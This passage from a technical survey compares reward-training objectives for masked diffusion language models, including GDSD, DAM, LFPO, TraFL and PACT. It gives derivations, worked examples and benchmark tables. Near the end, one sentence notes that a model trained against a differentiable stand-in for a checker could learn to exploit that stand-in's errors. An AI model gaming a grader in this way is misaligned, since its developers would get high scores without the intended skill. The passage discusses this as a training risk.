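$$p^*(x \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{Z(x_t)}\;p_{\text{old}}(x \mid x_t)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid x_t)^{\lambda}\,e^{\psi A(x)}.$$

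The teacher is not a separate network. It combines the stored predictions of the old model and the reference model with the advantage of the answer. Training minimises the squared difference of log-probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\Big[\big(\log p_\theta(x \mid x_t) - \log p^*(x \mid x_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

on answers from the usual decoder, masked at random. Answers with negative advantage need no special treatment, because their target is simply lower than their old value.

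#### Removing the normaliser

$Z(x_t)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible completion, so the simplest version of GDSD leaves it out. In the one-position example, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\psi = 1$, A has an advantage of 0.8 and B of −0.2. Without $Z$, the teacher's values are 0.445 for A and 0.655 for B. These add up to 1.10, so no probability distribution can match both. On samples from the old model, the closest fit gives A a probability of 0.383 instead of the 0.405 it would have with $Z$. With fresh samples from the current denoiser, A would get 0.405 even without $Z$, because the missing constant would average out of the gradient, as a baseline does in a policy gradient.

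The more careful version centres both the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities by subtracting each model's average over the whole vocabulary at each position. Since $Z$ is the same for every completion of a given text, it cancels. In the example, the old log-probabilities of −1.61 and −0.22 become −0.69 and +0.69. The advantages, centred in the same way, become +0.5 and −0.5. Adding them gives targets of −0.19 for A and +0.19 for B, which convert back to a probability of exactly 0.405 for A.

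#### How an update works

If we leave out the reference model and the normaliser, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$2\Big[\psi A(x) - \log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x \mid x_t)}\Big]\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x \mid x_t).$$

At the first update on a batch, the logarithm is zero, leaving the advantage times the gradient of the denoiser's log-probability. Tang and colleagues also weight the masking levels by $1/t$, so this first step is much the same as multiplying the gradient of the ELBO by the advantage, as FPO does. GDSD differs from FPO in later updates, when the bracket acts as a brake like the one in RSPO. RSPO measures the change once for the whole answer, whereas GDSD measures it separately at every partly masked text.

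Whether this closes the loophole of the ELBO depends on $\psi$. Suppose the wrong answer "4", "2", whose probability rose from 0.25 to 0.27 while its ELBO fell by more than 2, has an advantage of −0.25. The log-probability of its hidden tokens fell by 2.81 with both tokens hidden and by 1.61 with only the "2" visible, but rose by 0.12 with only the "4" visible. With $\psi = 1$, the target is a fall of 0.25 in each case. The change raises the average squared error from 0.06 to 3.8, so the loss strongly discourages it. But Tang and colleagues trained with $\psi = 10$, where the target is a fall of 2.5. The same change then reduces the error from 6.3 to 2.0, so training favours it even though it makes the wrong answer more likely. An objective without a likelihood ratio can therefore still move the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

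#### What the assumptions cost

Tang and colleagues assume that the same random masking applies to the old model, the reference model and the student. Sharing the masking when computing the loss reduces noise and has no drawback, as in VRPO. In the derivation, the assumption is stronger because it treats $p_{\text{old}}(x \mid x_t)$ as the true distribution of the old model's answers, given the unmasked tokens. That would hold for an ideal model that fills positions in random order. The rollouts come from a confidence-based decoder with a different distribution, so the teacher is a tilted version of a distribution that was not used for sampling. GDSD avoids putting this training-inference mismatch into a ratio, but the mismatch remains in the target.

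With a squared loss, if the student could match the teacher exactly, the optimum would be the same whichever answers it trained on, so old or mismatched samples would do no harm. But the student usually can't match the teacher, because the denoiser predicts hidden tokens independently and the reward depends on how they fit together.

Suppose both words of "she sells" are masked, and the four combinations of "she" or "they" with "sells" or "sell" are equally likely. Grammatical combinations earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With a tilt of 1, the teacher gives each grammatical sentence a probability of 0.366 and each ungrammatical one 0.134. No product of independent word probabilities can match this distribution. The average push on each word is zero, so the model learns nothing from the fully masked text. It has to learn from texts with one word visible, where the teacher raises the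 probability of "sells" after "she" from 0.5 to 0.731. The proof by Tang and colleagues assumes that the teacher's distribution is a product of separate token probabilities, which is true only if the reward is a sum of contributions from each token.

DTM avoids this problem because each of its targets is the distribution of a single token. In the blank text, that target is 0.5 for "she", which the denoiser can represent. Neither method removes the errors from filling several positions at once.

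#### Results on LLaDA and Dream

The table gives accuracies averaged over three answer lengths. ESPO is the strongest baseline on Dream and on most of the LLaDA tasks.

| | ESPO | GDSD without centring | GDSD with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, Sudoku | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
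| LLaDA, GSM8K | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 43.9 | 44.3 | 43.5 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

The largest gain, 19.6 points, is on Sudoku with Dream, and about half of it comes from centring. The gains on LLaDA are much smaller. In the same comparison, SPG scores 84.2% on GSM8K, so the lead there is 1.2 points.

Some of the small differences may not be real. Tang and colleagues evaluated each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy. A Countdown run of 10,000 steps has 100 checkpoints, so the best one could owe part of its score to chance. They applied this rule to all the models they trained, but took many of the baseline scores from earlier papers. On MATH500, the 1.1-point lead over ESPO amounts to five or six of the 500 problems.

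The effect of centring is hard to explain. On Dream, it adds 10 points on Sudoku and 16 on Countdown, although Tang and colleagues take the good results without it as a sign that the normaliser hardly matters. On LLaDA, centring lowers four of the six scores, perhaps because the model fits the training reward too closely. In one Sudoku comparison, the run with centring jumped to about 90% accuracy, while the run without it reached about 80%. But the run with centring was only about 50% accurate until roughly step 4,000, so stopping training a little earlier would have reversed the ranking.

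### An earlier squared loss and a related method

The idea of matching a tilted denoiser with a squared loss is older than GDSD. Rector-Brooks, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction*, proposed the loss

$$\Big(\log p_\theta(x \mid x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid x_t) - \log R(x) + \log Z(x_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $R(x)$ is a positive reward that plays the part of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Apart from the old model in the mixture, this is GDSD's objective. Their method, DDPP, deals with $Z$ in three ways:

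- DDPP-IS estimates $Z$ by sampling several completions of the partly masked text and averaging their rewards, which takes extra evaluations in every update.
- DDPP-LB adds a small output to the network that learns $\log Z$ along with everything else.
- DDPP-KL replaces the squared loss with the reverse KL divergence, so $Z$ drops out of the gradient, but the reward has to be differentiable.

Rector-Brooks and colleagues describe the loss above, which uses a factorised denoiser, as a faster, single-step version that adds an error. They also derive a version that follows the intermediate steps.

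Most of their tests were on images and proteins. In a task that rewarded a small image model for drawing only even digits, all three versions raised the average log-reward from −26.9 to between −5.7 and −3.1, and DDPP-KL did best. For proteins, they rewarded beta sheets, a common folded structure. DDPP-LB raised the share of beta sheets from 11% to 44%, compared with 28% for picking the best of ten samples from the original model. Laboratory tests detected transient expression of some of the designed proteins. The results show that the objective works with non-differentiable rewards, but the tests didn't cover long reasoning.

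#### Discrete Adjoint Matching

*Discrete Adjoint Matching* (DAM; Karrer et al., 2026) reaches the tilted target differently, by adapting adjoint matching, a technique for continuous diffusion models that carries the gradient of the reward backwards through the generation process. Text has no such gradient because a token can't change by a small amount, so DAM uses differences in reward between finished answers instead.

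It describes generation as a process in continuous time that reveals one token at a time. Let $y$ be the text $x_t$ with one more token revealed. The best rate for this move is the original model's rate multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{r(x)} \mid y\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{r(x)} \mid x_t\big]},$$

which compares how promising the text is after the move and before it. In the one-position example, the factor for A is $e/1.344 = 2.02$, and $0.2 \times 2.02$ is again 0.405. DAM's optimum is the same local target as DTM's.

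The difference is in the estimate. DAM samples several completions of $x_t$ and one of $y$ from the current model, although the formula calls for completions from the original model. To correct for this, it multiplies each completion's weight by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. When the text is nearly blank, this ratio is almost the importance ratio of a whole answer. In tests by So and colleagues, the corrected estimator had much lower bias and variance than one without these ratios. The tests used a 91-by-91 grid, small enough to compute the exact target. DAM converged to the target, while diffu-GRPO levelled off before reaching it.

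On LLaDA with 256 positions, the improvement over diffu-GRPO is confined to the planning tasks.

| | Before training | diffu-GRPO | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| MATH500 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 36.4 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 31.3 | 55.5 |
| Sudoku | 6.4 | 12.9 | 88.1 |

So and colleagues think that diffu-GRPO's approximations may simply be adequate for mathematics. They compare DAM with no newer method on these tasks.

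The Sudoku score of 0.88 is also too high for the tilted distribution alone to explain. The objective gives the reward a scale of 1, and the Sudoku reward lies between 0 and 1, so the tilt multiplies an answer's weight by at most e, or about 2.7. That could raise the average reward from 0.064 to about 0.16. The rest of the gain must come from a larger reward scale in training, an overshoot past the target, or the choice of decoder at test time.

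### What "likelihood-free" means

Chen and colleagues describe DTM as likelihood-free, and Tang and colleagues describe GDSD the same way. Tang and colleagues also class DMPO as ELBO-based, along with LFPO, which the next section covers. These labels don't fit together well, because DTM without its control variate and DMPO without its baseline both minimise a cross-entropy weighted by the exponential of the reward, except that DMPO's weights also include a ratio.

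In GDSD, Tang and colleagues treat the teacher as a common target of earlier methods and ask how each method measures the distance to it.

| Distance from the teacher | Resulting update | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | Raises the ELBO of each answer, weighted by $e^{\psi A}$ | DMPO, the positive part of wd1 |
| Reverse KL divergence | Policy gradient with a penalty for moving away from the old and reference models | SPG, UniGRPO and ESPO, approximately |
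| Squared difference of log-probabilities | Moves each prediction towards a set value | GDSD |

The last two rows of the table are more similar than they look. For a fixed partly masked text and fresh samples from the current denoiser, the squared loss and the reverse divergence have the same gradient up to a factor of 2. GDSD differs from a policy gradient mainly in that it uses older samples without an importance ratio.

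Whether the argument for an objective still holds when the ELBO differs from the log-likelihood is a more useful test than the objective's label. Cross-entropy with positive weights passes because its minimum is the tilted prediction at every partly masked text, and the proof does not require the ELBO to equal the log-probability of an answer. Importance ratios and KL penalties computed from ELBOs fail because they also depend on the variational gap. Negative weights on the ELBO also fail, unless another term restores the right minimum, as DTM's control variate does on average.

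DTM is sequence-likelihood-free by this test because it never needs the probability of a whole answer. GDSD barely qualifies, because when every token is hidden, $\log p_\theta(x \mid x_t)$ is the same number that diffu-GRPO uses as its estimate of the log-likelihood. Unlike diffu-GRPO, GDSD compares this number with a target for that particular text. DMPO partly qualifies, because it trains with a weighted cross-entropy but computes the weights from the probabilities of whole recorded trajectories under two frozen models. DAM does not qualify, because its weights contain probability ratios for nearly complete answers.

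Tang and colleagues criticize other methods along the same lines. They argue that SPG, UniGRPO and ESPO bias the update by using the ELBO in place of the likelihood, and that the exponentially weighted losses of wd1 and DMPO give answers with negative advantage so little weight that training wastes them.

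## Contrastive, balance-based and reward-gradient objectives

DTM and GDSD take their targets from a formula for the tilted distribution at a partly masked text. Other objectives contrast good answers with bad ones, or train the model to satisfy a condition on the probabilities along a denoising path. A few use the reward's gradient. Some developers describe their methods as likelihood-free, but most of these methods still estimate an answer's likelihood at some step.

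### LFPO: exaggerating or reversing a change

*LFPO* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiffusionNFT, a reward-training method for image generators, to text. Reward training has no known right answer to imitate, so *LFPO* uses DiffusionNFT's idea of implicit targets, which come from the difference between the current model and an older copy of it.

In each round of likelihood-free policy optimisation (LFPO), the older copy, $p_{\text{old}}$, writes ten answers per prompt, and each answer gets a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. LFPO divides the recorded denoising steps into eight equal segments and picks one step at random from each, so every update covers both early and late stages. For each chosen text $x_t$ it defines a positive and a negative target:

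$$\log p^{\pm}(\cdot\mid x_t) = \log p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_t) \pm \beta\,\big[\log p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t) - \log p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big],$$

up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $\beta$ sets the size of the exaggeration and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The loss interpolates between the two targets according to the reward:

$$r\,\mathrm{CE}(p^+,p_\theta) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{CE}(p^-,p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v).$$

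After the round, the older copy moves part of the way towards the current model.

Suppose the older copy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1.5$, the positive target is 0.89 and 0.11, and the negative target is 0.11 and 0.89. A high reward pushes the model further in the direction it has already taken, and a low reward pushes it back.

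At the default setting, $\beta = 1$, the positive target in this loss is identical to the current model, so the positive term has no gradient if the trainer holds the target fixed. At the first update, the older copy is also identical to the current model, so neither term has a gradient. Yet training with the positive term alone raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 69.7% to 78.3%, so the training code must include something missing from the printed loss.

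The missing piece is probably the sampled answer, since Wei and colleagues describe training the model to predict the finished answer from intermediate texts. A loss that scored each sampled token $v$ under the two targets would be

$$-\,r\log p^+(v\mid x_t) - (1-r)\log p^-(v\mid x_t).$$

LFPO's first update is the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by $\beta(2r-1)$, so it raises the probabilities of tokens in a right answer and lowers those of tokens in a wrong one. The push against a wrong token weakens as the model lowers that token's probability. For example, if the older copy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the model has lowered it to 0.2, then $p^-$ gives it 0.8, and the push has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2. On this reading, LFPO starts out close to FPO, which multiplies the gradient of the ELBO by the advantage. That would explain why Tang and colleagues class LFPO as ELBO-based.

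#### The flow-matching argument

Wei and colleagues justify LFPO through flow matching, a technique that trains a network to predict the velocity carrying a noise sample towards a data sample. They picture each token as a corner of the space of probability vectors and the mask as its centre. The model's velocity then points from the mask to the prediction $p$, and the ideal velocity points from the mask to the right token, written as a vector $e$ with a single 1. If $z$ is the network's raw output, their theorem is

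$$\nabla_z\,\mathrm{CE}(e,p) = p - e,$$

which is the difference between the two velocities.

The identity is correct, but it holds for every classifier that turns raw outputs into probabilities with a softmax, including an autoregressive language model. It equates a gradient with an error vector at one point, which doesn't make the two objectives equivalent. The flow-matching loss is the squared distance $\|p-e\|^2$, which has a different gradient with respect to the raw outputs $z$. With two tokens and a probability of 0.01 for the right one, both losses push the right token's raw output up, but the gradient's magnitude is 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.02 for half the squared distance.

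The theorem also assumes that the right token is known, so it has no bearing on whether LFPO estimates the reward gradient more accurately than a policy gradient does. In the revised paper, Wei and colleagues use "likelihood-free" only for the likelihood of whole sequences, because a cross-entropy loss consists of token log-probabilities.

#### Accuracy and denoising steps

The table compares LFPO with AGRPO, which estimates a policy gradient from randomly sampled denoising steps. The reasoning experiments start from LLaDA's base model and the code experiments start from DiffuCoder.

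| | Before training | AGRPO | LFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MATH | 30.6 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Average, six reasoning tasks | 57.2 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average, code tasks | 53.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| Denoising steps, reasoning | 1,202 | 1,226 | 1,043 |
| Denoising steps, code | 332 | 336 | 291 |

LFPO's lead over AGRPO could be due to chance. Over five seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points on reasoning and from −1.1 to 1.5 on code. Wei and colleagues therefore emphasise stability, reporting a standard deviation on GSM8K of 0.3 points for LFPO and 1.3 for AGRPO, although another table in the same paper gives 1.2 for LFPO. LFPO has a clearer advantage in training time, taking about 42 hours per run compared with 152 for AGRPO on the same eight processors.

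Implementation details matter more than the choice between these two methods. When LFPO picked its eight steps without dividing the answer into segments, GSM8K accuracy was only 72.3%. Replacing the older copy of the model at intervals, instead of updating it gradually, lowered the HumanEval score from 75.6% to 60.1%, below DiffuCoder's 72.0% before training.

LFPO cut the number of denoising steps by about 13% on both groups of tasks. The decoder stops once every position reaches 99% confidence or the predicted answer stays the same several times in a row, so the model must be settling on answers earlier. Wei and colleagues attribute this to straighter paths from mask to answer, but a model that had only become more confident would trigger the same rule. The baseline decoder is also very slow. Even with LFPO, decoding takes 891 steps on GSM8K for answers of at most 512 tokens, while the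 usual test setting fills two tokens per step. Speed on GSM8K rose from 0.051 to 0.057 problems per second.

LFPO also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Wei and colleagues warn that training may stall if the initial success rate is near zero, and suggest starting with supervised examples or easier problems.

### EMBR and PADRE: comparing pairs of answers

Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, contrasts finished answers directly. Under the reward-tilted distribution, the quantity

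$$d_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x) - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}$$

is the same for every answer to a prompt, namely $-\log Z$. The method, energy matching based realignment (EMBR), can learn this constant with a small network, or it can take two answers $x$ and $x'$ and minimise $\big(d_\theta(x) - d_\theta(x')\big)^2$, where the constant cancels. The resulting target for the difference between two answers is the same as RSPO's. The answers can come from any source that covers what the reference model can write, so EMBR can train on a stored set of preference pairs without importance ratios.

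The log-likelihoods remain intractable. Shankar points out that replacing them with ELBOs gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss, because the loss contains differences. The variant EMBR-U therefore uses the ELBO together with the upper bound from SPG, which puts the expression inside the square between two endpoints. It minimises the larger of the two squared endpoints. If $m$ is the middle of the interval and $w$ half its width, that is

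$$(|m| + w)^2,$$

so training is also rewarded for bringing the two bounds closer together, somewhat like DiPOD. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because EMBR-U uses SPG's expression without the constant that makes it a true upper bound. SPG can ignore that constant, but here it would change the weight of each pair, and without it the interval may not contain the true value.

With newly generated answers and 256 positions, EMBR-U scored 83.1% on GSM8K, 37.1% on MATH500 and 40.1% on HumanEval. The best of the older baselines, whose scores Shankar copied from other papers, reached 82.5%, 38.6% and 38.4%. With a fixed dataset, EMBR-U beat DPO by 10.3 points on GSM8K, but its score of 68.5% was no higher than LLaDA's score before training at any of the three answer lengths.

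A companion method, PADRE, replaces the likelihood with a pseudo-likelihood. The classical pseudo-likelihood is the product of each token's probability given all the other tokens. Shankar (2026) reports in *Pseudo-Likelihood Training for Reasoning Diffusion Language Models* that the objective has the same optima as policy-gradient training without needing exact likelihoods, and that it matches or beats diffu-GRPO on mathematics and code.

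### Trajectory locking and TraFL

In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) use a squared loss of the same form as the basis of TraFL (trajectory flow balancing), a method designed to preserve variety. They observe that the expected reward depends on the total probability of each answer, not on how that probability is divided among the denoising paths that lead to it. Training reinforces only the paths it samples, so a path that starts slightly more probable is sampled more often, gets more updates and becomes more probable still. They call this feedback trajectory locking.

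A small calculation makes the mechanism plausible. Suppose only two paths lead to the right answer, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. If each path had its own raw score, the exact policy gradient would raise the first score by 0.14 and the second by 0.07, so the more common path would pull ahead even without sampling noise.

Ahmadi and colleagues propose locking as an explanation but do not prove it. Their formal analysis uses an idealised update in which each path's probability grows at a rate set by its score. If that score were only the final reward, two paths to the same answer would grow at the same rate, and their relative probabilities would never change. To get exponential concentration, they have to assume that something else gives the paths different scores.

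They also prove that the variety of answers can't exceed the variety of paths, because each path ends in exactly one answer. A model confined to a single path can therefore write only one answer, but in other cases the bound is a weak constraint. A left-to-right decoder, for example, has one path per answer and can still write every possible answer. Losing alternative paths to the same text is harmful only when different solutions disappear too.

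#### The balance condition

TraFL borrows trajectory balance from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward instead of searching for the best one. The target is the reference model's distribution over paths, with each path reweighted by $e^{b\,r(x)}$. For a path $z$ that ends in answer $x$, the loss is the square of

$$\delta(z) = \log p_\theta(z) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(z) - b\,r(x) + \log Z.$$

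A small network predicts $\log Z$ from the prompt. At the optimum, paths to the same answer keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

On fresh samples, the gradient of TraFL's loss matches that of reward maximisation with a KL penalty, as does the gradient of GDSD's squared loss. Shankar derives the same result for energy matching. TraFL makes exactly one update per fresh batch, so with exact likelihoods it would move in the same average direction as a policy gradient with that penalty, and only the penalty could protect against locking.

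In practice, TraFL replaces the path log-probability $\log p(z)$ with the average log-probability of randomly masked tokens in the finished answer, using four pairs of complementary masks. Ahmadi and colleagues say that this isn't a sequence log-likelihood divided by length, but its average over random masks is exactly the ELBO divided by the number of tokens. TraFL therefore still uses a surrogate likelihood, with its variational gap. Ahmadi and colleagues also acknowledge that the implemented loss compares answers, not paths, so it can't directly correct an uneven split of probability between two paths to the same text.

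The TraFL paper criticises DMPO for estimating $Z$ from the current batch, because answers outside the batch then get no gradient. TraFL's learned $Z$ only partly avoids this, because it is a single number per prompt and contains no information about which unseen answers are good. The finite target does help, since the loss pushes a sampled answer back down once its probability exceeds the target, which leaves more probability for other answers.

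#### Evidence on variety

Ahmadi and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct and measured Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is right. Across four benchmarks and two answer lengths, TraFL gained 2.0 points on average and was the only method tested that beat the original model in all eight settings. Its largest gain was on MATH500 with 256 positions, from 50.2 to 54.6%. JustGRPO improved clearly on MBPP but fell below the original model on GSM8K and HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems not used in training, TraFL raised Pass@5 from 53.8 to 62.6% with 256 positions.

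A higher Pass@5 could also come from one solution method that works more reliably, so they gave GPT-5.4 two sets of 16 answers to each problem and asked which set had more varied methods. The figures are percentages of problems.

| | TraFL more varied | Original model more varied | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, all answers | 21.8 | 15.4 | 62.8 |
| MATH500, correct answers only | 12.4 | 5.1 | 82.5 |
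| LiveCodeBench, all answers | 20.9 | 23.0 | 56.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, correct answers only | 31.2 | 19.3 | 49.6 |

TraFL also beat ESPO on both benchmarks, and ESPO's outputs were no more varied than the original model's. Ahmadi and colleagues link this to the lack of an anchor to the reference model, but ESPO's objective also includes a KL penalty, so the strength of the penalty may matter more than whether there is one.

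The comparison of correct answers is confounded by accuracy, because a model that solves a problem in ten of 16 attempts has more chances to show a second method than one that solves it in three. On LiveCodeBench, where TraFL's accuracy rose most, its advantage appears only after the wrong answers are removed. A larger number of correct answers would produce the same pattern. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers from each model would control for this. The judge was also shown only finished solutions, so its verdicts are not evidence about how concentrated the denoising paths were.

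### PACT: a target for every step

TraFL's loss gives one number for an answer that the decoder may have written in 128 steps. In October 2026, Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, proposed a separate target for each step. Their method is PACT (potential-anchored consistency of transitions). Write $s_k$ for the partly masked text before step $k$. Its potential is the average exponential reward that the reference model would reach by completing it:

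$$h(s_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\big|\,s_k\big].$$

If the model followed the reward-tilted distribution, the probability of each step would change by exactly the factor by which the step changes the potential:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(s_{k+1}\mid s_k)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s_{k+1}\mid s_k)} = \log h(s_{k+1}) - \log h(s_k).$$

This is the logarithm of the factor that DAM uses. In the earlier example with one masked position, token A has probability 0.2 and reward 1, and token B has probability 0.8 and reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, choosing A raises the log-potential by 0.704 and choosing B lowers it by 0.296, which again gives A a target probability of 0.405. DAM estimates the factor by sampling completions, whereas PACT trains a small network, $f \approx \log h$, that takes the denoiser's internal representation of the partial answer as input.

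#### The loss and its anchors

PACT samples 16 steps from each rollout. For step $k$, which fills the positions $\sigma_k$, it minimises

$$\Big(\sum_{i\in\sigma_k}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_i\mid s_k)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i\mid s_k)} - f(s_{k+1}) + f(s_k)\Big)^2 + \sum_{s\in\{s_k,\,s_{k+1}\}}\Big(f(s) - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The first term compares the step's log-ratio with the gain in potential. It uses the probabilities of the revealed tokens, which the denoiser gives exactly, so PACT needs neither an ELBO nor a clipped importance ratio. The second term contains the reward anchors, which pull the potential of each partial answer towards the scaled reward of the finished answer. For a finished answer, $f$ equals $r(x)/\beta$ by definition.

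The anchors give early steps information about the reward. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so a network that gave all partial answers the same potential would satisfy the first term everywhere except at the final step. Without the anchors, information about the reward would have to spread backwards from that step.

They also introduce a bias, which Singh and Belilovsky acknowledge. The anchor's optimum is the average of $r/\beta$, but the log-potential is the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is at least as large. The anchor also averages over the current model's completions, while the log-potential is defined over the reference model's. An unbiased target would need extra completions or importance weights, and $e^{r/\beta}$ varies enormously when $\beta$ is small.

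At PACT's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the difference can be large. In the example, the true log-potential before the step is 8.39, but the anchor's target is 2. The true gain from choosing A is 1.61, which corresponds to raising its probability fivefold, from 0.2 to almost 1. With the anchor's value, the gain would be 8, which would require a probability above 1. The two terms of the loss therefore can't both reach their minimum, and the trained model is a compromise between them.

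#### Why errors can cancel along a path

Write $\delta_k$ for the expression inside the first square, and suppose that the log-ratio also includes the choice of positions. When the residuals of all steps are added up, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_k \delta_k = \log\frac{p_\theta(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z)} - \frac{r(x)}{\beta} + f(s_1).$$

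This is the trajectory-balance residual, with the potential of the blank answer in place of $\log Z$. If one step has a residual of +2 and another has −2, the residuals cancel and the whole-path loss is zero, even though the first step is too probable by a factor of about seven and the second is too improbable by the same factor. PACT's loss for the same two steps is 8.

The cancellation affects learning more than it affects the final optimum. If the whole-path residual were zero on every possible path, the path distribution would be the tilted one and each step would be right. But with a few rollouts per prompt, a whole-path loss gives very little information about which step to correct. PACT's local targets supply that information if the learned potentials are good.

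#### Ablations

PACT raised LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 79.2% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 32.4% to 44.4% on MATH500 with 256 positions. Singh and Belilovsky varied one setting at a time on GSM8K.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 89.1 |
| 8, 32 or 64 scored steps instead of 16 | 88.4, 88.6, 89.4 |
| Temperature for choosing positions 0.05, 1 or 5 instead of 0.2 | 88.8, 88.3, 89.3 |
| Position choice trained through the denoiser's confidences | 87.7 |
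| Position choice trained through a separate module | 88.6 |
| $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 89.1, 87.3, 86.0 |

One standard error is about 0.9 points, so only $\beta$ clearly affects the results. A larger $\beta$ moves the target closer to the reference model but also shrinks the gradient, so the weaker results may reflect too little training rather than the change in target. Scoring 64 steps made each update take more than twice as long and brought no reliable gain, probably because steps of the same rollout share one final reward.

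The exact condition covers the choice of positions as well as tokens, yet adding the position term didn't help. FEROM reports a similar result, but MAPG gained about three points from its version of the term. Singh and Belilovsky suggest that the model can change the confidences that set its decoding schedule instead of improving its answers. But the separate module can't do that, and it didn't help either.

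None of the ablations removes the anchors or replaces the step-by-step loss with its whole-path sum, so the evidence for the central idea comes mainly from the comparison with TraFL.

#### The comparison with TraFL

Singh and Belilovsky trained TraFL with PACT's rollout settings and reward. They tried three values of the reward multiplier $b$ because Ahmadi and colleagues don't give one. The best checkpoints reached 81.5% on GSM8K with $b = 0.05$, 83.4% with $b = 1$ and 72.0% with $b = 10$, compared with 89.1% for PACT. All three runs peaked within 300 steps and then declined, while PACT was still improving at step 775.

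The gap is large, but the comparison has several limits, most of which Singh and Belilovsky list themselves:

- They wrote the TraFL code themselves, although its loss agrees with the published equations to seven decimal places.
- The three values of $b$ span a factor of 200, and a value between them might do better.
- They scored one answer per problem, while TraFL's developers aim for variety and report Pass@5.
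- The reward included points for format, whereas TraFL's original reward was simply right or wrong.

The two methods also measure probability differently, which matters more for the argument about cancellation. TraFL uses a noisy average over random masks, and PACT uses the recorded steps. With $b = 0.05$, TraFL's target change per token is about the same as PACT's, and Singh and Belilovsky attribute the failure of that run to mask noise larger than the target. This noise could therefore explain part of the gap without any cancelling errors. A whole-path loss computed from PACT's own step probabilities would distinguish between the two explanations.

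### Following the gradient of the reward

All of these objectives treat the reward as a number that arrives after the answer is finished. If the reward is itself a neural network, training can also use its derivative, which indicates how to change each token to raise the score. The obstacle is that choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative. A common relaxation replaces the chosen token with a mixture,

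$$\tilde{x}_i = \operatorname{softmax}\big((z_i + \epsilon_i)/\tau\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the denoiser's raw output at position $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. At a low temperature $\tau$ the mixture is almost a single token, but it still changes smoothly with the weights. The reward network scores the mixture, and the trainer passes the derivative back through the sampling steps to the denoiser.

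DRAKES uses this approach for biological sequences. *IDRF* (Gromadskii, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated it on designing 200-letter DNA sequences, where the reward is a network's prediction of how strongly a sequence activates genes. DRAKES raised the average score from 0.18 to 5.61. The share of sequences that a separate predictor rated as accessible to the cell's machinery rose from 2.0% to 92.3%.

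IDRF applies a clipped policy gradient to the recorded steps, so it doesn't need reward gradients. It replaces the KL penalty with a comparison between two denoisers, a frozen reference and an auxiliary trained continually on the current model's samples. If the auxiliary predicts hidden tokens in those samples much better than the reference does, the model has moved away from the reference distribution. Gromadskii and colleagues prove that when the auxiliary is optimal, the difference between the two denoising losses is at least the KL divergence. A poorly fitted auxiliary makes the penalty too small. The comparison also detects when the model repeats one easy sequence, because the auxiliary soon learns to predict that sequence almost perfectly.

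Mathematics checkers and unit tests can't supply the derivative that DRAKES needs. A checker compares a finished number with the solution and can't score a token that is 60% "4" and 40% "7". Similarly, a program containing a token that is part "+" and part "−" doesn't run. Even if a checker accepted such input, its result would jump between 0 and 1, and the derivative would be zero almost everywhere. Trainers could fit a differentiable model to the checker's results and use its gradient instead, but the language model could then learn to exploit that model's errors, as happened with the separate grader for intermediate steps.

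## What comparisons between the methods show

If estimating an answer's likelihood were the main obstacle, methods that avoid the estimate should clearly outperform those that rely on it. Singh and Belilovsky published PACT in October 2026, along with scores they had collected for ten other ways of training LLaDA-8B-Instruct with rewards. They class d1, SPG, MAPG and RSPO as likelihood-based, and DTM and PACT as likelihood-free. The table shows a selection of the scores with 256 positions, as percentages of problems solved.

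| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
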